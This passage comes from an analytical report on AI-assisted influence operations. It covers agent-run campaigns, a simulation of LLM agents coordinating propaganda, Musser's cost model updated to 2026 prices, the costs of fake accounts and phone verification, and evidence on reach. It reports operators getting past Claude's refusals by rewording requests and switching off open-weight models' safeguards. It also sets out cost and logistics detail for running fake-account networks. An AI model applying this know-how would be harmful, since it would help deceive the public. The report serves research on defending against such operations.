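IntelEye denies that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. Posting on both sides fits that explanation, but it also fits an attempt to inflame an argument, and the public evidence doesn't settle which it was. Sellek did confirm that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents. He said that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and that the agents weren't very successful at boosting engagement.

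His description also qualifies the claim that agents handled "every stage", because in IntelEye's case people bought the accounts, nine in ten of which were useless. For the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, the claim of full automation rests mainly on what US officials told the newspaper. A Meta report from the month before gives it some support, describing AI working inside automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with "minimal human intervention".

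Campaigns like these were probably still the exception in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* analyzed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The uses of AI it reports include assistants' tasks, such as adding images to posts and translating material for new audiences. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, who studies AI and cybersecurity, told the Times that campaigns led by agents will likely become more common as the technology spreads.

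### An experiment: agents that coordinate themselves

Someone also has to coordinate the fake accounts. At the IRA, managers issued the keywords, and each member of Burkhard's trio had a role. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could coordinate accounts without a human manager.

Researchers simulated a social network similar to X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these leaned toward the campaign's message and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw a feed of recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

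The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared strategy.

| Average result | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Goal, teammates and shared strategy |
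|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per operator post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post by ordinary users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The operators coordinated almost as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they held strategy sessions. They copied posts that had done well and boosted one another. Even the operators who knew only their goal gave 82% of their re-shares to one another, probably because they were all posting the same hashtag. The extra organization brought more re-shares from ordinary users, but not more comments or a more varied audience.

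Orlando and colleagues write that the agents got no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to their appendix, the instructions in the second condition included explicit directions to coordinate. It is therefore unclear how spontaneous the coordination was, and part of the improvement may have come from agents following these directions. Such coordination would still be useful to a sponsor, who could replace a shift manager with a list of names and a paragraph of instructions.

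The "ordinary users" were agents running on the same model, so their behavior is poor evidence of how people would respond. The group was also small and promoted only one hashtag. The researchers later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses that the study was only a simulation but argues that automated campaigns of this kind are already technically possible. The Times report from six months later suggests he was right that they are possible.

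### A forecast: AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, predict something more capable than any of the operations above. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
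- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

They expect that one adversary could run thousands of personas this way. The swarm could test huge numbers of message variants, spread the ones that worked, and stay inside a community for years, slowly changing how its members talk. According to the article, whether the resulting harms occur depends on how platforms, advertisers and news organizations behave.

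The article appeared in January 2026, and findings that Anthropic and the Times published later support parts of it. The exile network's agent had lasting memory and responded to people in real time. IntelEye's agents controlled about 1,000 working accounts. But the exile network kept human reviewers, and IntelEye's agents seem to have been clumsy. None of Anthropic's nine cases clearly has all five properties, and none shows agents improving their own messages through mass testing. The Chinese and Iranian campaigns may come closer, though it isn't clear that their agents remembered past exchanges or adjusted to readers' reactions.

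### What people still do

People chose the aims in every case where the evidence shows who chose them. People also provided money. The UAE-linked operator funded the network of fake influencers, and the Mashhad office paid for promotion on more than 100 channels. Someone had to obtain accounts on social media or, as in Bangladesh, with the AI company. Some operations needed local people with real voices or real jobs, such as the radio station's employees and the two intended speakers at the UN. People also approved the content, most formally in the exile network. Anthropic noticed a similar division of work in its hacking cases, where humans still picked the targets and reviewed the results even when agents did nearly everything in between.

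The table grades the cases by how much work was done without a person directing each step. The boundaries between grades are rough, especially in the middle.

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Polished and multiplied posts | Chose the messages and drafted many posts | AI-assisted |
| Central African radio | Wrote scripts and contracts, helped assess staff | Chose topics, ran the station | AI-assisted |
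| Russian state-media desks | Drafted, translated and captioned | Chose sources, edited, broadcast | AI-assisted |
| Iranian institutions | Wrote plans and manuals, adapted bulletins | Set aims, distributed content | AI-assisted |
| UAE-linked operation | Researched targets, wrote reports and testimony | One person directed the work and paid for amplification | AI-assisted |
| Malaysian platform | Built the targeting system and dashboards, rewrote news | Sold the service, set targets | Partly automated |
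| LKM's news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles in a standard pipeline | Dealt with clients, set political slants | Partly automated |
| Exile network | Held conversations, produced content from stored instructions | Set the rules, reviewed and approved content | Partly automated |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Wrote stories in batches for scheduled videos | One person built and maintained the system | Nearly autonomous |
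| Campaigns in the Times report | Ran accounts, posted, coordinated | Set goals, modified the models, bought accounts in IntelEye's case | Nearly autonomous |

A more automated operation can still have more insiders. The UAE-linked operation was only AI-assisted, yet Anthropic found one person operating it. The exile network's agent could work on its own between sessions, but at least four employees of the movement's media outlets took part, along with the people who reviewed its drafts.

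## What automation does to the cost of an operation

The exile network kept people to check its AI agent's drafts, while the man in Bangladesh let a program produce and queue his stories with very little checking. Cost may explain part of the difference. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) set out the first explicit model of what a propagandist saves when a language model writes the posts. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, knew of only one earlier public attempt at anything similar, a lecture on the economics of deepfakes. Musser's cost model covers only the production of short social media posts.

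### The cost of a post

A post written by a person costs w/L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write per hour. If a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 12 posts in that time, each post costs 50 cents.

For a human-machine team, Musser adds three quantities:

- α (alpha), how many times faster a person can prompt a model and review its draft than write a post;
- IC, the computing cost of one draft; and
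- p, the share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit.

Each draft costs w/(αL) in wages and IC in computing. If only a share p of the drafts is usable, the team has to get through 1/p drafts for every post it publishes. A published post therefore costs:

(w/(αL) + IC) / p

The team is cheaper than a writer when this cost is less than w/L. Because computing costs little compared with wages, this requires roughly that α > 1/p. The ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed must therefore exceed the number of drafts needed, on average, to get a usable one. A reviewer who works four times as fast as a writer breaks even when about one draft in four is usable.

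Musser's main result is also a break-even of one in four (p = 0.25). This is the average over 10,000 random combinations of inputs, which Musser drew from plausible ranges because nobody outside a troll farm knew the true values. In 95% of the combinations, the break-even fell between 0.12 and 0.51.

Almost all of that spread comes from α, which is also the number with the weakest evidence. Musser's range for α, from 2 to 10, comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code. Checking a line of code is different from checking whether a comment sounds like a Texan's, so the true break-even could be far from one in four. But even at the pessimistic end of the range, where about one draft in two must be usable, models could probably already meet the break-even rate when Musser wrote. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles,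 and only two missed the intended point.

The wages and quotas come from Russian operations. BuzzFeed News found job ads from 2014 and 2015 in which the IRA offered 40,000 rubles a month. Musser converts this to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars, a wide range because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and the ads left the hours unclear. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, a troll farm apparently linked to the IRA, offered a job to a reporter from Fontanka, a St. Petersburg news outlet. The job paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, with a quota of 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. An older BuzzFeed article implied that IRA staff who ran Twitter accounts wrote only five or six tweets an hour.

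Marat Burkhard's account of the IRA provides a check on these numbers. His quota was 135 comments per 12-hour shift, or about 11 an hour. His pay was 45,000 rubles a month, or about $4.70 an hour at the exchange rate used for Savchuk's pay. Each comment therefore cost the IRA about 42 cents in wages, close to Musser's average of 44 cents.

### Ten million posts

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, reviewing is six times as fast as writing, and computing costs about one cent per draft. Suppose a sponsor wants 10 million posts, three in four drafts are usable, and a person works 2,000 hours a year.

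Writing 10 million posts by hand takes about 667,000 hours. If a model drafts them, reviewers have to read 13.3 million drafts to get 10 million usable ones, which takes about 148,000 hours at 90 drafts an hour. If the sponsor posts every draft unread, computing is the only cost that grows with the number of posts.

| | Written by hand | Drafted by a model, all reviewed | Drafted by a model, posted unread |
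|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per post | 36 cents | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost of 10 million posts | $3.65 million | $0.94 million | $0.1 million |
| Work | 333 person-years | 74 person-years | A handful of people |

Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimated from the data Twitter released on operations between 2018 and 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million tweets in total, accounts linked to Saudi Arabia about the same number, and accounts linked to Turkey about 15 million. Some of these tweets came from simple automated accounts, such as ones that posted verses from the Quran.

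The dollar figures in the table are much less certain than they look. Musser's own estimate of the saving from a human-machine team averages about $3 million for the same number of posts and the same p, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The cost shares are more reliable than the totals. Reviewers' wages make up about $810,000 of the $940,000 in the middle column, or 86%, so a sponsor who has already replaced the writers has only one large cost left to cut. Reviewers are also the last people to read the content before the public does. Replacing the writers removes about 260 person-years of work, but someone still sees every post and can hold back one that invents a crime or calls for violence. If the sponsor then drops the reviewers, nobody inside the operation reads most of what it publishes.

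Posting messages without reviewing them has its own risks. If p is 0.75, a quarter of the 10 million posts would be unusable, and some would be embarrassing. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which any reviewer would have caught. Musser thinks full automation could still suit a campaign meant only to distract people, because the quality of each post hardly matters. The cheerleading posts that King and colleagues found in China had that purpose.

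Some sponsors also have little reason to want the savings. Chinese officials apparently got no extra pay for their posts, so a model would save them time but would lower the government's wage bill only if the government also cut their jobs. Musser speculates that a department whose rewards depend on its headcount might avoid AI. Private firms that sell influence operations have a stronger motive because they can keep whatever they save.

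### The same campaign at 2026 prices

Computing has become far cheaper since Musser's paper. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists the October 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Musser assumed a post of 40 tokens, which cost about a quarter of a cent to generate with GPT-4. Luna can generate a post of that length for less than a hundredth of that price.

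An agent also has to read its instructions and the conversation it is joining, so a more realistic estimate might be 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per draft. At that length, a draft costs $0.0002 on Luna, and 10 million drafts cost $2,000. The same 10 million cost $20,000 on Claude Haiku 4.5 at Anthropic's listed prices. They would cost about $750 on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, run on a commercial host, at the prices in LM Market Cap's *OpenAI API pricing*.

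Sponsors don't need to pay to build a model either. Musser put the cost of training one from scratch at $4.6 million, and the cost of adapting an existing open-weight model at $600. If the adapted model is almost as good, training a new one pays off only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. The Chinese government produces slightly more than that, an estimated 448 million posts a year, but many separate offices write them, and no single office would recover the cost. Musser also found that cheap open-weight models limit how much monitoring by AI companies can raise a propagandist's costs.

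The share of usable drafts, p, is harder to update because it depends on the task and the operator's standards. Models write better and in more languages than in 2023, which should raise p toward 1. The Bangladeshi operator seems to have found his drafts good enough to use with minimal oversight, though he wanted only simple, "hot and aggressive" stories for people he expected to believe them.

In Musser's terms, a model's safeguards lower p when it refuses a request, and lower α when people spend time negotiating with it. Claude refused or partly refused several requests from the company behind the Malaysian platform, including after identifying one document as material for political defamation. According to Anthropic, the operators responded by negotiating milder wording so they could keep building. Operators who switch off an open-weight model's safeguards, as most of those in the Times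 report did, can avoid both effects.

Suppose, then, that p is 0.95 and a draft costs $0.0002, while wages and reviewing speed stay the same.

| 10 million posts | 2023 assumptions | 2026 assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts reviewed | $0.94 million, 74 person-years | $0.64 million, 58 person-years |
| Posted unread | $100,000 | $2,000 |

With the newer numbers, a campaign that posts drafts without review becomes 50 times cheaper, but one that reviews them costs only about a third less. Even if computing were free and every draft usable, a reviewed post would still cost w/(αL), a sixth of the cost of writing it by hand. Reviewers cost about six times as much as computing in the 2023 example and about 300 times as much with the newer numbers.

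A sponsor can also have people check only a sample of the posts. Checking one in 20 would take about three person-years, and a second model could screen the rest for a few thousand dollars. The reviewers would still know what the operation was, but they would never see most of its output.

A lone operator or a small contractor can't afford to have 10 million posts reviewed, but a large state program easily could. The $0.64 million cost would have been only about 5% of Project Lakhta's spending in 2016. If a sponsor that rich gets rid of its reviewers, the reason is more likely to be speed or secrecy than money.

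### Accounts and phone numbers

Musser warns that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Most platforms text new users a code to enter, and vendors now sell phone numbers that can receive these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms in every country.

Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of 10 cents on X or Instagram and 11 cents on TikTok, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial."

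Location affects the cost of verifying an account more than AI does. The average verification cost 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 26 cents in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Verification also costs more on messaging apps, at 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Their users can see one another's phone numbers, so an operation aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers think demand from influence operations probably caused the increase. They found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

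List prices understate the cost of a working account because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. If the buyer gets no refund, a 21% success rate means each working account costs nearly five times the list price. Nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye bought were useless, so each working one cost ten times what it paid per account, though at prices like these that is still only about a dollar.

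Platforms also delete accounts. In late 2025 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga, bought fake engagement and traced it to 30,011 accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that an average of 50.4% of them were gone five weeks later, up from 13% in 2024. X had removed 82% and TikTok 4%.

If an operation on X lost 82% of its 1,000 accounts every five weeks, it would need about 8,500 replacements a year, costing $850 at 10 cents each. The larger loss would be the followers and posting history that made the old accounts credible. The 82% loss rate is for cheap spam accounts, which platforms may catch more easily than carefully built personas.

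Building up an account takes time and some money. The Malaysian platform ran each of its roughly 1,000 accounts for a while before using it, to make it look real, and kept changing the internet addresses the accounts connected from. The IRA had similar expenses. Its accountant's budgets, which Holt describes, included web domains, proxy servers (which hide where a connection comes from) and "developing accounts" on Twitter. AI agents can do some of the posting that builds up an account, but the operator still has to pay for the connections and wait for the account to age.

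### Engagement, advertising and local people

Fake popularity is cheap too. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views on seven platforms. They report a cost of €252, but they give the same total for a separate advertising test, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The amount is at least roughly right, because they also report paying about $230 in cryptocurrency for the purchases. In an earlier test, the NATO StratCom COE spent €300 and received only 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers.

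These purchases buy activity from other fake accounts, which can make a post look popular even if no real person has read it. They don't require a language model, and they were cheap before operators had AI agents and still are.

Advertising can reach real people. In the center's advertising test, researchers ran ads on five platforms from purchased fake accounts. For €130 they got 206,234 views, about 63 euro cents per thousand, but only 200 likes. They spent another €121 on 17,442 fake comments for the same ads. Accounts ready to run ads cost considerably more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube, but the whole test was still inexpensive.

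Using a language model to write ads doesn't lower the price of ad space. Advertising was a small part of the Russian budget even when people wrote everything. In the first half of 2018, the accountant's budgets included just over $60,000 for Facebook ads, $6,000 for Instagram ads, and $18,000 for bloggers and for developing Twitter accounts. Together, these items were less than 1% of the more than $10 million that Project Lakhta proposed to spend in that period.

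AI also does little to reduce the cost of using local people. The IRA spent an average of about $800 on each of its American activists. A model could have written the recruiting messages, but the IRA would still have needed people to attend rallies in person.

### Does $1.25 million a month shrink to $20?

Popular accounts of AI propaganda often compare the cost of a troll farm with the price of a chatbot subscription. Unreplug's *Troll Farms Don't Need Trolls Anymore*, a blog post that AI wrote as part of a marketing experiment, compares the IRA's 400 employees and $1.25 million a month with one person and about $20. The headline of the Washington Examiner's opinion article *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West* (2026) similarly contrasts the Soviet Union's billions with Russia's "$20 AI subscription".

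The $20 figure is about right for text alone. At Luna's prices, $20 buys about 100,000 drafts, which would have taken Burkhard about four years to write at his quota.

But the $1.25 million, a U.S. Department of Justice figure, was the budget for all of Project Lakhta, not just its US operation. Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) gives RBC's total for the US operation as $2.3 million over two years. That is about $96,000 a month, less than a tenth of the figure in the popular claim.

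The $20 also doesn't include the wage of the person using the software. At Musser's midpoint wage, a full-time operator would cost about $900 a month. One subscription might not be enough, either. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

A fairer comparison starts with the US desk's budget and keeps the costs that AI doesn't replace. RBC's total included about $120,000 for promotion on social media and $80,000 for the activists, and most of the rest went to Russian staff. Suppose that two operators, each on an IRA manager's pay of about $2,100 a month, supervised AI agents that did all the other work. Suppose also that models and accounts cost another $1,000 a month, a generous estimate at the prices above.

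| Monthly cost | US desk, from RBC's figures | Two operators with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and other running costs | $87,500 | $4,200 |
| Promotion on social media | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| American activists | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| AI models and accounts | Included in running costs | $1,000 |
| Total | $95,800 | $13,500 |

On these assumptions the cost falls by about 86%, or sevenfold, whereas the popular claim implies a fall of more than 60,000-fold. Even the sevenfold figure may be too optimistic, because the US desk ran at least 118 accounts and communities with more than six million subscribers in total, and none of the 2026 cases shows two people with AI agents building a following of that size. A sponsor could get closer to $20 by giving up the ads and the activists, but would then have a smaller operation than the one it replaced.

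Promotion and activists made up about 9% of the US desk's spending. In the automated version they make up more than 60%, because their cost stays the same while wages fall to almost nothing. Most of the sponsor's money would then go to advertising platforms and local activists, who don't need to know they are part of an influence operation, rather than to employees who know they are.

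## Whether more output brings more influence

Posts help a sponsor only if people read them. In discussions of AI propaganda, "scale" can mean four things: how many posts an operation publishes, how many accounts it runs, how many languages and audiences it targets, and how many people it reaches. AI makes posts almost free and translation easy, but it helps less with accounts. A sponsor can increase its posts, accounts and languages without gaining any readers.

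Influence operations struggled to find readers before they had AI. In October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six fake networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had linked three of them to China and three to Iran. According to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026), the networks produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) got no likes.

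### A fake news site before and after AI

The best before-and-after evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators adopted AI. Until September 20, 2023, they copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators revealed the change by leaving in some of the model's notes, including one stating that GPT-3 had generated the article.

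Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything on DC Weekly before the BBC exposed it that December, and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This figure is cautious because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier months before the slump as their baseline. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

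The site's content also became more varied. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, which is low if it sticks to one topic and high if it mixes many. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the researchers call it almost double. This measures variety within a typical article, not across the whole site. The change in sources is better evidence. Before using AI, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant. With AI, they could add the slant to a mainstream story or translate a Russian one.

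To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement. The older articles raised it slightly more, but neither that difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant.

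AI let DC Weekly's operators publish far more without a detectable loss of quality. But the older articles were copied from other outlets, so the test doesn't compare AI with the writers of a troll farm. Copying also takes little labor, so the site may never have had many writers to replace. Wack and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for the site's readership, and the survey doesn't measure it, because its participants were recruited to read the articles.

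### Fewer posts in more languages

Two Six Technologies found that the suspected pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts it studied on X roughly halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, though many people had expected AI to flood social media with propaganda. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase.

The content changed more than the quantity. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with the help of AI translation. More of them also stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

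Most accounts gained no audience from this. The typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers. They averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, some of which came from other fake accounts.

Two Six Technologies has a commercial interest in these findings, which it published in a blog post promoting its full report. Its method also excludes throwaway accounts made to spread a single story, and accounts that post only about another country's politics and never mention Russia, China or Ukraine. These are among the accounts that AI makes easiest to produce. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, many times more than the company's count. The halving therefore applies to long-lived, openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese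 accounts, and the total volume of propaganda may not have fallen.

X's count of 200,000 accounts shows effort, but as DiResta points out, evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. X said that only 200 of those accounts were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the case.

### Which operations reached people

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale. The table lists Anthropic's nine influence cases alongside four of OpenAI's from 2026. Two of the OpenAI cases, "Tech and Tariffs" and "Data Center Bandwagon", come from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The other two are "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and "No Bell", which placed pro-Russian articles in African media.

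| Operation | Rated by | Category | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Anthropic | One | None beyond fake accounts and local influencers |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | OpenAI | One | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| LKM's news sites | Anthropic | Two | Little engagement with most articles |
| Malaysian platform | Anthropic | Two | Only unverified figures from its own dashboard |
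| Exile network | Anthropic | Two | Genuine engagement unknown |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | Three | None found beyond the channels that posted the videos |
| Iranian institutions | Anthropic | Three | Distribution by channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| UAE-linked operation | Anthropic | Three | No confirmed broad attention |
| Central African radio | Anthropic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets |
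| "Trolling Stone" | OpenAI | Low Four | Articles on Argentine news sites, but few reactions on Facebook |
| "No Bell" | OpenAI | Low Four | Articles on African news sites, but few Facebook followers |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Not rated | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; at least one broadcast |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | OpenAI | Not rated | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |

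The categories describe where content appeared, which can differ greatly from how many people saw it. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, even though Anthropic found no sign of a wider audience. "No Bell" is in Category Four because news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who apparently doesn't exist. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

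All three operations in Category Four used outlets that already had audiences. Anthropic concludes that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came through state media, on radio and television. An employee who uses Claude to write captions for a Russian broadcaster immediately reaches an audience that the broadcaster built over many years. LKM Company published thousands of articles, but on new sites with no existing audience.

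These cases may understate what AI can do. Both companies sometimes shut down operations early, and Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. More skilled sponsors may also avoid hosted models. The Iranian campaign in the New York Times report, which ran on open-weight models, gathered nearly 80,000 followers, though a follower count doesn't show how many were real people or paid attention.

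### Eleven stories that did spread

The operation behind DC Weekly shows how propaganda can get attention without a large volume of posts. Most of the site's articles were probably there to make it look like a real newspaper. The operators placed a few invented stories among them, such as one claiming that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Microsoft later named the campaign Storm-1516.

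*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) tracked 11 of the campaign's stories about extravagant purchases by Zelenskyy or his wife between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories contained words that few people had previously used about the couple, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", so the researchers could measure how much of the conversation each story took up by comparing the four weeks before its release with the weeks after.

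| Average share | Four weeks before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X about the Zelenskyys that used a story's keywords | Under 0.1% | About 7.5% | About 1% |
| Posts on X about the Zelenskyys that implied corruption | 10% | 17% | Back to about 10% |
| Google searches about Zelenskyy that used a story's keywords | 0.1% | Over 5% | About 2.5% |

X users posted about the couple about 75,000 times a day, so 7.5% would be roughly 39,000 posts in a week. Some of these could have come from fake accounts, but the results held when the researchers removed the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people were curious. Each effect faded within weeks, and the campaign kept people talking about the subject by releasing new stories. Over 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts that implied corruption by about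 a tenth.

The campaign released only about one known story a week across all subjects, and it spread its stories mainly through paid influencers with large followings. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign influence operations, studied 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of bots. AI can write such a story in seconds, but the sponsor still has to pay to reach an influencer's followers.

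### Attention without persuasion

Warren and colleagues measured what people talked about, so none of this shows that the stories changed anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy. A post mocking the Bugatti story, for example, would count toward the story's share of posts.

Earlier research on the IRA, which had a staff of hundreds and a large budget, gives reason to doubt that more output brings more influence. A 2023 study by Eady and coauthors in *Nature Communications* examined Americans' exposure to the agency's tweets during the 2016 election, and an earlier study examined Twitter users in 2017. According to Warren and colleagues, neither study found any change in political attitudes or behavior among people who saw the tweets.

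Warren and colleagues object that such studies compare people who saw the original posts with people who did not. If people in the second group hear a false story from a friend who retells it in their own words, the comparison misses the effect. The criticism is fair, but it shows only that an indirect effect could exist.

An operation may also succeed without persuading the public. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the study, says in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what people believe. Some politicians spread the stories themselves. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine, though she may well have opposed the aid anyway.

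### Reasons to expect larger effects

Better writing than the IRA's might have persuaded more people. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3, which is primitive by 2026 standards. They showed Americans either real articles by foreign propagandists or articles by GPT-3, and measured agreement with the main claims. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and could be as persuasive as the propagandists' when a person improved the prompts or picked the best results.

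Repetition might add to the effect, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when AI rewords the message each time, so that the posts look like the independent opinions of many people. A human staff could also reword each message, but few employees with a quota of 135 comments would take the time.

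Conversation may also bring influence because an agent, unlike a post, can answer a person's particular objections. The exile network's agent also had people's attention from the start, but only because the network had cloned the account of an activist they knew. Anthropic reports no evidence on whether the agent changed their views.

Experimental results are hard to apply to covert posting because participants have agreed to read an article or talk to a chatbot, and they usually finish. A social media user can scroll past a post in less than a second, and may see replies that contradict it. Suppose a message persuades 5 in 100 people who read it carefully, but only 1 in 1,000 people who could see it read it carefully. It would then persuade 5 of every 100,000 people who could see it. Doubling its persuasiveness would persuade 5 more, while an influencer who got ten times as many people to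 read it carefully would add 45.

AI might also give influence operations new ways to reach an audience. In October 2026 a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention. If chatbots pick up claims from obscure websites, then thousands of articles that no person reads could still have some influence.

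Some operations can work with only a few readers. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure for Chinese operations that combine online manipulation with offline coercion of critics. A dissident who gets hundreds of abusive messages may stop speaking in public even if nobody else sees the messages.

### What cheap labor changes

If attention stays scarce, cheap labor mainly changes which attempts are worth making. An attempt is worth making when its chance of catching on, multiplied by what that would be worth to the sponsor, is greater than its cost. If an attempt costs $500 in wages and has a one in 100 chance of catching on, success has to be worth more than $50,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5 and the chance stays the same, success only has to be worth more than $500.

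More output gives a sponsor more chances for a story to catch on. If each story has a 1 in 100 chance, a sponsor who tries ten has about a 10% chance that at least one will catch on, and a sponsor who tries 100 has a 63% chance. In the first quarter of 2026, Storm-1516 produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian military intelligence unit paid for the campaign's AI tools, though this doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. But each story's chance should fall as other sponsors also produce more, because the stories compete for the same readers.

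Lower costs also bring in sponsors who could not have paid for a troll farm. The operation "Trolling Stone" served the interests of a single criminal defendant. It used a contractor in Pakistan and attacked Rolling Stone's Argentine edition in comments under the magazine's posts about music. "Data Center Bandwagon" was probably run by a private Chinese company whose clients were provincial governments.

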